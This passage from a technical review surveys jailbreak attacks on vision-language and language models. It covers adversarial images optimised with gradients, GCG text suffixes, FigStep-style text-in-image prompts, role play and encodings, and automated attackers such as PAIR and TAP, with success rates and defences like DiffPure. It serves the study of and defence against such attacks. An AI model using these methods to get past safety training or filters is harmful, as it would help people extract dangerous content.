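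The most useful comparison would be an image with random changes of the same size. In the toy example such changes do almost nothing, but a real model might respond to them, especially when the limit is 64/255 or there is no limit. Qi and colleagues' results don't include this control, though their test of a defence provides some indirect evidence.

### Removing the pattern with a diffusion model

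The defence, DiffPure, tries to remove an adversarial pattern before the image reaches the vision-language model. It first adds random noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{1 - \sigma^2} \; x + \sigma \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets how much to add. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, then reconstructs the picture. The noise should mask the attacker's pixel changes, and the diffusion model should restore a natural-looking image without them. Qi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with $\sigma$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

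For the image with a limit of 32/255, purification with $\sigma = 0.5$ cut the share of toxic continuations from 59.4% to 32.7%, slightly below the 34.8% for an ordinary image. But for the image with a limit of 16/255, purification with $\sigma = 0.25$ cut the share only from 53.6% to 49.8%.

Qi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of image and noise level. In nine, toxicity came within five percentage points of the ordinary image's level. In the other three, all involving the images with the two smaller limits, it stayed at 48% to 50%. More noise didn't always reduce toxicity. For the 16/255 image, it was 37.5% at $\sigma = 0.5$ but 48.1% at 0.75. The researchers describe all three noise levels as effective and don't discuss the exceptions.

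The model still receives an image after purification, so the cases where purification worked are further evidence that the optimised pattern caused the effect. They don't completely rule out ordinary noise as the cause, because DiffPure would remove that too. The test covered only toxic continuations from MiniGPT-4, so it is unknown how well purification would have worked on the 40 harmful instructions.

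The attacker in this experiment didn't know about the defence. Fox and colleagues recount a principle from earlier research on adversarial examples, that a defence needs testing against an adaptive attack, which is designed to overcome that particular defence. Otherwise a defence can look strong only because it makes useful gradients hard to find. An adaptive attacker facing DiffPure would treat purification as part of the model and look for an image that still worked on average across the random noise DiffPure adds. Qi and colleagues warned that such an attack might succeed but didn't try one, so their results show only that DiffPure often removes patterns that weren't designed to survive it.

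Purification also does nothing about people who run an open model on their own computers, because they can leave it out.

Qi and colleagues were pessimistic about the main alternatives. They thought adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs, required too much computation for models of this size. Methods that guarantee a correct answer for changes within $\varepsilon$ are generally designed for a fixed list of categories rather than free text, and for a small $\varepsilon$, which an attacker who doesn't need stealth can exceed.

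Attackers can also use gradients against a separate filter that inspects images. Fox and colleagues report that Meta tested Llama Guard Vision, its filter for harmful content in text and images, against PGD with a limit of 8/255. The filter's error rate on harmful content rose from 21% to 70%.

### When a lower loss does not help

The attacker wants harmful compliance, but PGD minimises the loss on chosen texts. Hao and colleagues tested how closely lower loss corresponds to harmful compliance by saving images at different points in the optimisation and measuring the success of each. The image with the lowest loss was often not the most effective, and some images with a moderately higher loss succeeded where the lowest-loss image failed.

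The shape of the loss around its minimum may explain why some adversarial images work on new requests and others don't. An attacker optimises the image on one set of requests, and the loss for a new request is slightly different. If the minimum is narrow, the image may no longer be close to the minimum for the new request. An image in a wide, flat region is more likely to work for both the original requests and the new one.

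Their own attack starts with pictures related to the subject of the request, optimises them with a limit of 32/255, and keeps several whose loss is near the minimum. It succeeded 77.75% of the time on MiniGPT-4, compared with 41.56% for Qi and colleagues' method in the same test. Part of this advantage may come from trying each request with several images, which gives the attack more chances to succeed.

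In the same test, MiniGPT-4 gave a harmful reply to 32.71% of requests without any image, so the 2023 method's optimised image apparently added less than nine percentage points. But that average covers 13 categories, and in five of them, including financial, legal and health advice, the model already answered between 68% and 90% of plain text requests. In the other eight, the average success rate rose from about 4% to about 13.5% with the image. Some of that rise may come from attaching any image, because the baseline was text alone.

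### Results on newer open models

The 2023 figures now belong to history. MiniGPT-4 complied with about 40% of harmful instructions even when the picture was ordinary, and newer open models generally have more safety training. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* repeated Qi and colleagues' method on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, and compared it with two later methods called UMK and UltraBreak. All three attacks had full access to the model's gradients. A language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request, and the success rates on three sets of requests, in per cent, were:

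| Attack on Qwen2-VL-7B | SafeBench | AdvBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.41 | 0.38 | 26.19 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 0.95 | 0.38 | 5.42 |
| UMK | 97.78 | 70.00 | 54.76 |
| UltraBreak | 81.59 | 72.69 | 57.26 |

The 2023 method produced fewer harmful replies than no attack at all. The paper doesn't explain this result. The image may have made the model refuse more often or give replies that had little to do with the request, and the judge would have counted both as failures. The researchers report that they used the original derogatory sentences, but also that every method used the same small set of requests from SafeBench, so it is not entirely clear how they made the image. One repeat on one model shows that the 2023 method can fail on a newer model. It doesn't show that the model resists optimised images, since the other two attacks succeeded.

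Both successful attacks add text to the request. UMK takes an image made by Qi and colleagues' method and optimises it further together with a string of text. *Align is not Enough* (2025) also optimises a universal image and a string of text, over repeated rounds where each influences the other.

UltraBreak's extra text is written by hand and contains a request for a list of steps and an instruction on how to begin the reply. On SafeBench, text without the image succeeded only 15.87% of the time, so the image accounts for most of the attack's 81.59% success rate.

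UltraBreak also changes what counts as getting closer to the target. In Qi and colleagues' objective, a reply has to match the target texts word for word, and an equally harmful reply in different words earns nothing. UltraBreak compares meanings instead. It averages the word vectors in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the probability of each word coming next, to get an expected vector $\mu_t$ for position $t$. The loss is small when this vector points in about the same direction as a target vector $e_t$:

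$$L_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t) \right)$$

The target vector $e_t$ is a mixture of the target words from position $t$ onwards, so words that would fit later in the sentence can also count as a match. Returning to exact word matching lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen2-VL-7B from 81.59% to 72.38% on SafeBench and from 72.69% to 57.69% on AdvBench.

During optimisation, UltraBreak randomly rotates, resizes and moves the image and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, mainly to help the image work on other models. Without these measures, the attack's success rate on Qwen2-VL-7B was higher on SafeBench (89.84%) but lower on AdvBench (63.27%). The measures also produced patterns resembling letters in the image instead of shapeless noise.

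These experiments provide better evidence for universal images than the 2023 study did. The researchers optimised one UltraBreak image on 50 SafeBench requests and tested it on 315 others. They also tested it on AdvBench, a separate collection, where it succeeded on nearly three quarters of the requests. Without an attack, Qwen2-VL-7B almost never complied with AdvBench requests. However, UltraBreak's targets were replies that agreed to harmful requests, unlike Qi and colleagues' targets, so the image had to generalise less.

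*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) also used a phrase of agreement as the target. It reports success rates of up to 93% on SafeBench with a single image against the most vulnerable models.

Optimised images can also make newer models answer questions about photographs wrongly. Fox and colleagues used PGD with a limit of 16/255, which reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 87.4% to 76.8% and that of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision from 42.8% to 36.2%. The smaller fall for Llama isn't good evidence that it is more robust, because its accuracy before the attack was well below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full set of questions, which suggests a problem with the test set-up. The attacks were also short, with at most 30 steps compared with Qi and colleagues' 5,000.

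## Why images are easier to optimise than text

Qi and colleagues found that optimising text took more computation than optimising images for the same goal, and worked less well. The usual explanation is that pixels vary almost continuously, while tokens are discrete. An attacker can therefore follow a gradient through the space of images in small steps, but with text the gradient gives only a rough indication of which token to change. If that is right, the same objective should be easier to reach through an image.

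### How finely the input can vary

Pixels are discrete, with 256 levels for each colour value, but one level is such a small step that the loss usually changes only a little. Replacing a token swaps its vector for another entry in the vocabulary table, so an attacker can change "shelf" to "cupboard" but can't choose a vector partway between them.

Images that work as jailbreaks can also lie in connected regions. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes an attack that joins two jailbreak images by a smooth curve and finds more working images along it. An attacker can't join two texts this way, because the points between them don't correspond to any tokens.

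Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible inputs. A 224-pixel image, which takes up 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input, has $256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$ possible sets of pixel values. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are only $(10^4)^{32} = 10^{128}$ texts of 32 words.

These numbers are weak evidence, because even $10^{128}$ is far too many possibilities to try one by one. The difficulty of a search depends more on how much each attempt helps with the next. Guessing a number between 1 and 1,000,000 takes at most 20 tries if the answer is always "higher" or "lower", whereas guessing a four-digit PIN may take 10,000 because a wrong guess gives no clue. A text of about 90,600 words would have as many possible versions as the image, but its tokens would still be discrete. Many of the possible images also give the language model nearly the same input, since it receives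 only 32 vectors. The size of an image helps mainly because small changes to many pixels add up, as in the earlier toy example.

### Using a gradient on tokens

Once the tokens have become vectors, the calculation is as smooth for text as for images, so backpropagation gives a gradient for the vectors of a text prompt too. If a position holds token $a$ with vector $e_a$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, then replacing $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

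$$L_b - L_a \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and multiplying $g$ by the vocabulary's embedding table scores every possible replacement token. The tokens with the most negative scores are the most promising swaps.

The approximation is reliable only close to $e_a$, and $e_b$ may be far away. Suppose the loss at a fraction $t$ of the way from $e_a$ to $e_b$ is $2 - t + 3t^2$. The slope at the start is −1, so the formula predicts that the swap will lower the loss from 2 to 1, but it actually raises the loss to 4. Moving a tenth of the way would lower the loss to 1.93, but no token exists there. With pixels, the attacker could take that small step and then recalculate the gradient.

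An attacker could ignore the vocabulary and adjust the input vectors freely, as in prompt tuning. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) remark that such attacks are fairly trivial in their experience. But the resulting vectors usually match no tokens, and public chatbots don't accept vectors. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, search a continuous space and then convert the result into tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests, neither method made Vicuna or LLaMA-2-Chat produce any of 100 harmful strings.

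An image needs no such conversion, so an attacker can get much the same effect by uploading a picture in an ordinary chat window.

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

Carlini and colleagues tested whether ARCA and GBDA, two of the best text attacks available in June 2023, could make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Against Vicuna, ARCA's best result was the 8% reported earlier, and GBDA's was 1%. Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak to find prompts that would have worked.

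Researchers tested text attacks on tasks with known solutions. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded the next token from GPT-2, a small older model. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers picked rare outputs like this, which about one sequence in a million produced, and tested whether the attacks could find a sequence that produced them. Brute force had already found a solution to every task, so any failure meant that the attack had missed it.

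ARCA solved 11.1% of the tasks and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The target outputs were harmless and GPT-2 had no safety training, so the test measures the power of the search, not model safety. But it does show that the low success rates against Vicuna were poor evidence of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues then used PGD on images, with toxic phrases from the same collection. They started from random noise, set no meaningful limit on the changes and allowed at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. It needed only small changes, and the smallest were on LLaVA. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by their own averages the difference is three to five times. The test only checked for the chosen phrase, so the 100% success rate shows that the attack can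 control a few words, not that it can get useful help with a crime.

The researchers had used images to show that some input vectors lead a language model to produce harmful output, but they had not established whether any sequence of real tokens would do the same. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed against models with safety training.

### A matched comparison

Qi and colleagues compared text and images under more equal conditions. They replaced the image's 32 vectors in MiniGPT-4 with 32 text tokens and optimised these on the same 66 sentences, with the same batch size and number of steps (5,000). The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attacks but still ended with a higher loss than any of them, including the one that could change each pixel by at most 16/255.

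The optimised text succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at identity attacks, 20 percentage points below the unlimited image, and 68.9% of attempts at disinformation, 22 points below. On violence and crime it succeeded 24.0% of the time, less than half the rate for an ordinary picture with no attack. If the 40 instructions split between categories as estimated earlier, the text succeeded about 46% of the time overall, compared with 40% for the ordinary picture and 82% for the unlimited image. The ordinary picture is an imperfect baseline because the text attack used no image.

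Although the text attack had a higher loss than the 16/255 image attack, it did better on disinformation (68.9% to 58.9%) and about as well on toxic continuations (54.8% to 53.6%). The comparison is therefore evidence that images are easier to optimise, but weaker evidence that they always jailbreak better.

Qi and colleagues warned that better methods for searching over tokens might narrow the gap. They had used AutoPrompt, a method from 2020.

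### How GCG made text optimisation work

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and adjusts the tokens so that the model is more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to score the possible swaps, as described above, and keeps the 256 best at each position, or 5,120 in total. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each and makes the swap with the lowest actual loss. Each step therefore takes hundreds of forward passes, while a step of PGD on an image takes one forward and one backward pass.

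AutoPrompt also tests a shortlist, but only at a single position chosen in advance. GCG's candidates can come from any position. That sounds like a minor change, but with the same number of forward passes it made a large difference:

| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix, 100 new requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
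| One suffix, 100 new requests | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

These results support Carlini and colleagues' conjecture, at least for the two models. They also weaken Qi and colleagues' comparison as evidence about the limits of text attacks, because AutoPrompt turned out to be far from the best search method available.

The choice of target probably mattered too. AutoPrompt succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B when the target was a reply agreeing to the request. Qi and colleagues used the same optimiser on a larger Vicuna inside MiniGPT-4, but they targeted abusive sentences and succeeded only about 46% of the time. The requests and the judging also differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the target.

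Optimising text remains laborious. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several attempts to reduce the computation GCG needs, including one that changes several positions at once and another that trains a model to write suffixes. *GhostPrompt* (2026) calls optimising discrete text inherently difficult and instead works with a continuous distribution over possible tokens. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents GCG as the representative attack on tokens, more than three years after GCG's release.

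### Models that turn images into tokens

If continuity explains the advantage of images, then removing it should remove the advantage. Some models make this test possible by converting images into discrete tokens. For each part $i$ of the image, an encoder computes a vector $h_i$, and the model replaces it with the nearest entry $c_k$ in a fixed list called a codebook:

$$q_i = c_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - c_k \rVert$$

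A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient through this step is zero. A larger change makes $q_i$ jump to another entry, just as a word swap does in text.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Meta's Chameleon, which turns each image into 1,024 tokens. They trained a small network, the "tokenizer shortcut", to imitate the codebook step smoothly so that they could compute gradients through it. When they optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, the images succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for GCG and 2.5% with no attack. By their estimate, a successful image took a little over a third as much computation as a successful GCG text.

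But the researchers measured the 71.3% success rate with the shortcut in place of the real tokeniser. With the real tokeniser restored, the success rate of the same images fell to 47.5%. For images made with another version of the shortcut, it fell from 70.0% to zero. GCG doesn't need a shortcut, so on Chameleon as Meta released it, the text attack had a higher success rate than the image attacks. GCG might have done better still with more steps, since Rando and colleagues ran it for 200 and Zou and colleagues had used 500. An attacker with a private copy of Chameleon could leave the shortcut in, but could just as well retrain the model.

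Other work suggests that the shortcut was partly responsible. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) used a straight-through estimator, which uses the real codebook when the model runs forwards but skips it when computing the gradient. The attack can then check each image against the real tokeniser. Changes of at most 2/255 reduced the average accuracy of UniTok, an image tokeniser, on three classification tests from 84.1% to zero. The accuracy of a language model that used UniTok fell from 66.9% to 10.0% on questions about images.

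Bhagwatkar and colleagues also made that model write captions they had chosen, including insults and a request for money. They give examples but no success rate, and their tests don't cover refusals. In a separate analysis of another tokeniser, even failed attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens, so the difficulty is changing them usefully.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Q-MLLM* and propose codebooks as a defence. They added codebooks to a model similar to LLaVA and tested it with ImgJP, a gradient-based image attack designed to make the model reply with agreement. None of the ImgJP images produced a harmful reply, however large the permitted changes. Against Qi and colleagues' method, the model avoided harmful replies 97.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5 without the defence.

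Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the codebook interrupting the gradient, but a straight-through estimator gets around that problem, and they used a similar approximation to train the codebook. They tested the two attacks in their original set-ups, so the results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

### Text and images on newer models

The ease of optimising pixels doesn't guarantee a jailbreak on every kind of model. *GPO-V* (2026) also describes pixels as easier to optimise, but says that the usual objective, making the model begin its reply with fixed text, works only moderately well on diffusion language models. These models refine many tokens of a reply together instead of writing strictly from left to right.

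*FORCE* (2025) compared GCG with PGD on five vision-language models, using requests from a collection called MaliciousInstruct. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Optimised text (GCG) | Optimised image (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 74 | 61 |
| InstructBLIP | 53 | 84 |
| Idefics3 | 34 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5 | 5 |

Neither the image attacks nor the text attack was consistently better. *FORCE* prepared the text on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, so for most of the targets the comparison mainly measures how well the text transfers to a different model. LLaVA-1.6 is the exception. It is built around a Mistral model, so the text attack on it was close to a direct one, and it outperformed both PGD and *FORCE*'s improved image attack, which reached 69%.

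## Harmful prompts written or searched for without gradients

Most jailbreaks that people share online are ordinary sentences written without gradients, whereas the suffixes that GCG produces usually look like gibberish. A readable prompt and an optimised image both work by changing what the model conditions on.

### The same parameters, a different input

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, so that the probability of a reply is $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Rewriting a request from $x$ to $x'$ leaves $\theta$ alone. If $H$ is the set of replies that would count as harmful compliance with the original request, the attacker wants an $x'$ for which

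$$P(H \mid x') = \sum_{y \in H} p_\theta(y \mid x')$$

is larger than $P(H \mid x)$. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, define a jailbreak in nearly these terms. The definition also covers images made by gradient descent, since they leave $\theta$ unchanged too. What differs is how the attacker finds $x'$.

A prompt can change a model's output without changing its parameters, as when a user asks for an answer in French instead of English. Context can also affect whether the model refuses a request. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Vicuna gave harmful replies to 36.5% of harmful requests sent on their own, but to only 18.5% when an invented, harmless conversation came first. An attacker looks for context that raises the rate instead.

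The most familiar black-box attacks use pretexts or role play, presenting the request as fiction, research or the speech of a character. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced testers wrote 726 prompts, of which 254 used role play or a hypothetical persona and 124 used persuasion. Other black-box attacks put the request in a form that safety training probably covered poorly, such as an encoding, a less common language or an unusual output format. With a vision-language model, the attacker can also move the request into an image, as written words or as a picture of its subject.

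### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why such prompts work, and later research still relies on both.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, it can include harmless-looking instructions that rule out the usual wording of a refusal. The model then can't both follow the instructions and refuse in its usual way. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself, citing the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 is based. In outline, that objective is to maximise

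$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(\text{ordinary text})]$$

The first term in the training objective is the average score that a learned model of human preferences gives the model's replies. The second penalises drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The third rewards predicting ordinary text. Only the first term can reward refusals, and it also rewards helpfulness, so training produces a compromise. A bigger model or more data would not remove the conflict between these goals.

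The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn from internet text how to read an encoding without ever seeing an encoded request refused.

Wei and colleagues tried about 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

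The paper's best evidence for competing objectives comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in the instructions. GPT-4 answered 8 of the 32 requests when the rules excluded common refusal phrases, and none when the same rules were reversed. It answered 7 when told to begin with an agreeing phrase and 2 when told to begin with a plain greeting, but a difference of five requests is weak evidence.

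To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues encoded the requests and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude v1.3 answered 12. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 1, and 29 of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, since an attack can't exploit an ability the model lacks. However, GPT-4 answered just 3 when only the request was encoded, so unfamiliar input doesn't fully explain the attack's success. Wei and colleagues suggest that the readable part of a reply helps steer the model towards refusing, and that encoding the reply removes this help.

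Training a model to refuse one family of prompts can work, but the model may also refuse harmless questions asked in the same style. The most successful role-play prompt from a public website got GPT-4 to answer 24 harmful requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 31, but Claude v1.3 answered none. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and it refused even a harmless question in the same role-play prompt. Prompts that combined several techniques still worked on Claude, and the best of them got it to answer 27 requests. On a larger set of 317 requests, one combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

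Techniques can succeed together on requests where each fails alone. One of the combinations joined a request for an agreeing start, a ban on refusal phrases and an encoding. On Claude v1.3, these had succeeded separately on 0, 5 and 12 requests, or at most 17 different requests, but together they succeeded on 21. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can, in combination, fall outside what safety training covered. The result on Claude fits that hypothesis, but it also fits competing objectives, because two of the three techniques work by putting instructions in conflict with refusal.

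The two explanations share a weakness: they can account for almost any successful attack after the fact. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the closed models or their training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

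Some attacks fit neither explanation well. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* breaks a harmful request into milder questions, mixes them with unrelated ones and presents them all as images of text. The images and the mix of questions may be unfamiliar to the model, which would be mismatched generalisation. But the splitting fits neither explanation well, because each question may be one that a well-trained model ought to answer, and no instruction has to conflict with refusal. The harm comes from the answers taken together, so to refuse, the model would have to work out the purpose of the whole set.

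### Requests shown as images

An image can carry a harmful request in a form that anyone can see, unlike the optimised images described earlier. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction between visual prompts and visual perturbations. A visual prompt works because the model can read the words or recognise the object, whereas a perturbation relies on precise pixel values that usually mean nothing to a person and that the attacker normally needs gradients to find.

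FigStep is the best-known attack that puts written words in the image. The image contains a harmful request phrased as an unfinished text, and the typed message neutrally asks the model to complete it. Gong and colleagues tested the attack on six open models with the 500 questions in their SafeBench collection. They tried each question five times, judged the replies by hand and counted a success if any attempt worked. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for the same questions asked as plain text.

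To find out which part of the attack mattered, they tried other versions on 50 of the questions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question as text | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All of FigStep's wording as text | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Plain question in an image | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The second and fourth rows contain the same information, so the difference between them is good evidence that moving words into an image can weaken refusals, at least for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. CogVLM's low figures for text are less informative, because it handled messages without an image badly and often replied that the image didn't contain the answer. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark used to test 17 models, assesses the basic reliability of replies separately from their risk. This should help prevent such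 confusion from being mistaken for safety.

LLaVA-1.5 answered 32% of the plain questions as text but none when they appeared in an image (third row). An image is therefore not enough by itself, and presenting the request as something to complete evidently matters too.

Adding random noise to the image did not stop FigStep, presumably because the words remained legible. Gong and colleagues also used gradients to hide the words from view. Much as Shayegani and colleagues had done, they optimised a noisy image until the vision encoder gave it nearly the same features as the written request. This did not raise the success rate. On three topics, the disguised version succeeded 80%, 38% and 80% of the time, and the readable one 82%, 38% and 86%.

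*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared images of written words with pictures of the subject. It took 1,680 questions in 13 categories, replaced the key phrase in each with a reference to an image, and supplied the phrase in that image as a generated picture, as written words or as both. In five categories, including legal and financial advice, the smaller of the two LLaVA-1.5 models already answered at least 79% of the text-only questions. Across the other eight, the average attack success rate was about 11% with text alone, 16% with a generated picture and 55% with written words. Adding the picture to the words made almost no difference.

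The typed question was the same whether it came with the picture or the words, so the gap between 16% and 55% comes from the images. A generated picture may fail to convey the phrase. For example, it is hard to show in a picture which kind of fraud the user means.

### Why text refusals may not carry over

The language model learned its refusals from text, but it learned to read visual tokens from training on images. That training may have included thousands of examples of transcribing text in images and few or none of refusing requests written in them. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, a term that the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) also applies to multimodal models.

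To look for signs of this inside the models, Gong and colleagues plotted the last layer's vectors for harmful and harmless questions in two dimensions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups as text but overlapped in FigStep's format. This would be expected if the models had trouble telling harmful images from harmless ones. But a two-dimensional plot of vectors with thousands of dimensions can hide differences that the model still uses. In CogVLM, the two kinds overlapped even as text, so the plots don't explain all three models.

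Training a language model to process images can also weaken its existing refusals. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful replies to 45.0% of harmful plain-text requests, compared with 36.5% for Vicuna, the language model it was built from. Since the requests contained no images or unfamiliar formats, the likely cause is the extra training, which changed the language model's parameters. Meta avoided this in Llama 3.2 Vision by freezing the language model and adding new layers that have no effect when there is no image. This design preserves refusals of text requests but doesn't extend them to images.

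The content of the image also affects how often the model complies. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues attached either a relevant or a random picture to 300 harmful questions. With random pictures, LLaVA-1.5 complied about 5% of the time on illegal activity and 2% on hate speech, and the rates were much higher with relevant ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its visual training, which contained no safety examples, when the picture is relevant, and mainly on the underlying language model when it is random, but they didn't test this directly.

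### Letting a model rewrite the prompts

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time and some ingenuity. In *Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement*, or PAIR, a language model does the writing. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave an attacker model a forbidden goal and instructions for persuading another model, the target. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker receives the reply and the verdict and tries again. In symbols, the next prompt is a sample from the attacker's own distribution,

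$$x^{(k+1)} \sim p_A\left( \cdot \mid \text{goal}, \; x^{(1)}, y^{(1)}, s^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(k)}, y^{(k)}, s^{(k)} \right)$$

where $y^{(k)}$ is the target's reply to prompt $x^{(k)}$ and $s^{(k)}$ is the judge's verdict. The target sees each prompt afresh, without the earlier attempts.

For each of 100 harmful requests, Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations of at most three prompts each. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% with GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1.

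These rates depend on the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, which missed 47% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 7% of the others in a check against human labels. The misses would lower PAIR's measured success, while the false alarms would raise it, especially since the search can try up to 90 times and stops at the first reply the judge flags. The near-zero results for three models suggest that Llama Guard rarely flags plain refusals, so any false alarms probably come from vague or evasive answers.

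A model that resists PAIR may still be vulnerable to attacks that use images. On seven of SafeBench's ten topics, a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 5.1% of questions asked in plain text and 76.9% of those asked with FigStep. The contrast is large, although the requests and judging differed from those in Chao and colleagues' PAIR test.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker writes several variations of each prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies and keeps the best prompts for the next round. With GPT-4 as the target, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests using 28.8 queries on average, while PAIR succeeded on 60% using 37.7. With GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% and PAIR on 78%.

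Limiting the attacker to writing one variation at a time reduced the method's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning kept the success rate within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but nearly doubled the number of queries needed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, search and human trial and error as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes an input, scores it and uses the result to choose the next. TAP and GCG also both shortlist candidates before trying them on the model, with GCG using the gradient to do this and TAP using the evaluator.

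One gradient, however, gives a direction for every pixel value in an image, while PAIR's attacker model has to guess what to change from a few sentences of reply and a verdict. It can guess well because it has learned from human writing how people persuade each other. It can also make large changes, such as replacing one pretext with another, without needing the loss to change smoothly in between. PAIR's judge scores the actual reply, whereas PGD lowers the loss on chosen texts. Hao and colleagues found that this loss does not reliably predict harmful compliance.

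A search that adjusts its prompts to the target's responses can succeed where a fixed list of prompts fails. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences meant to stop outside text, such as an incoming message, from hijacking an AI assistant. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search in which a language model suggested changes to the prompt succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

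### Results from 2025 and 2026

Images do not always make prompts more effective. Van Doren and Ford paired each of 363 image-based prompts with a text-only version that followed the same strategy. They sent both versions to four models, and 17 people rated the replies without knowing which model or kind of prompt had produced them. Mistral's Pixtral 12B gave harmful replies about 62% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus 39%, GPT-4o 19% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 11%. Text-only prompts were slightly more effective overall, and image-based prompts were clearly more effective only on Qwen VL Plus.

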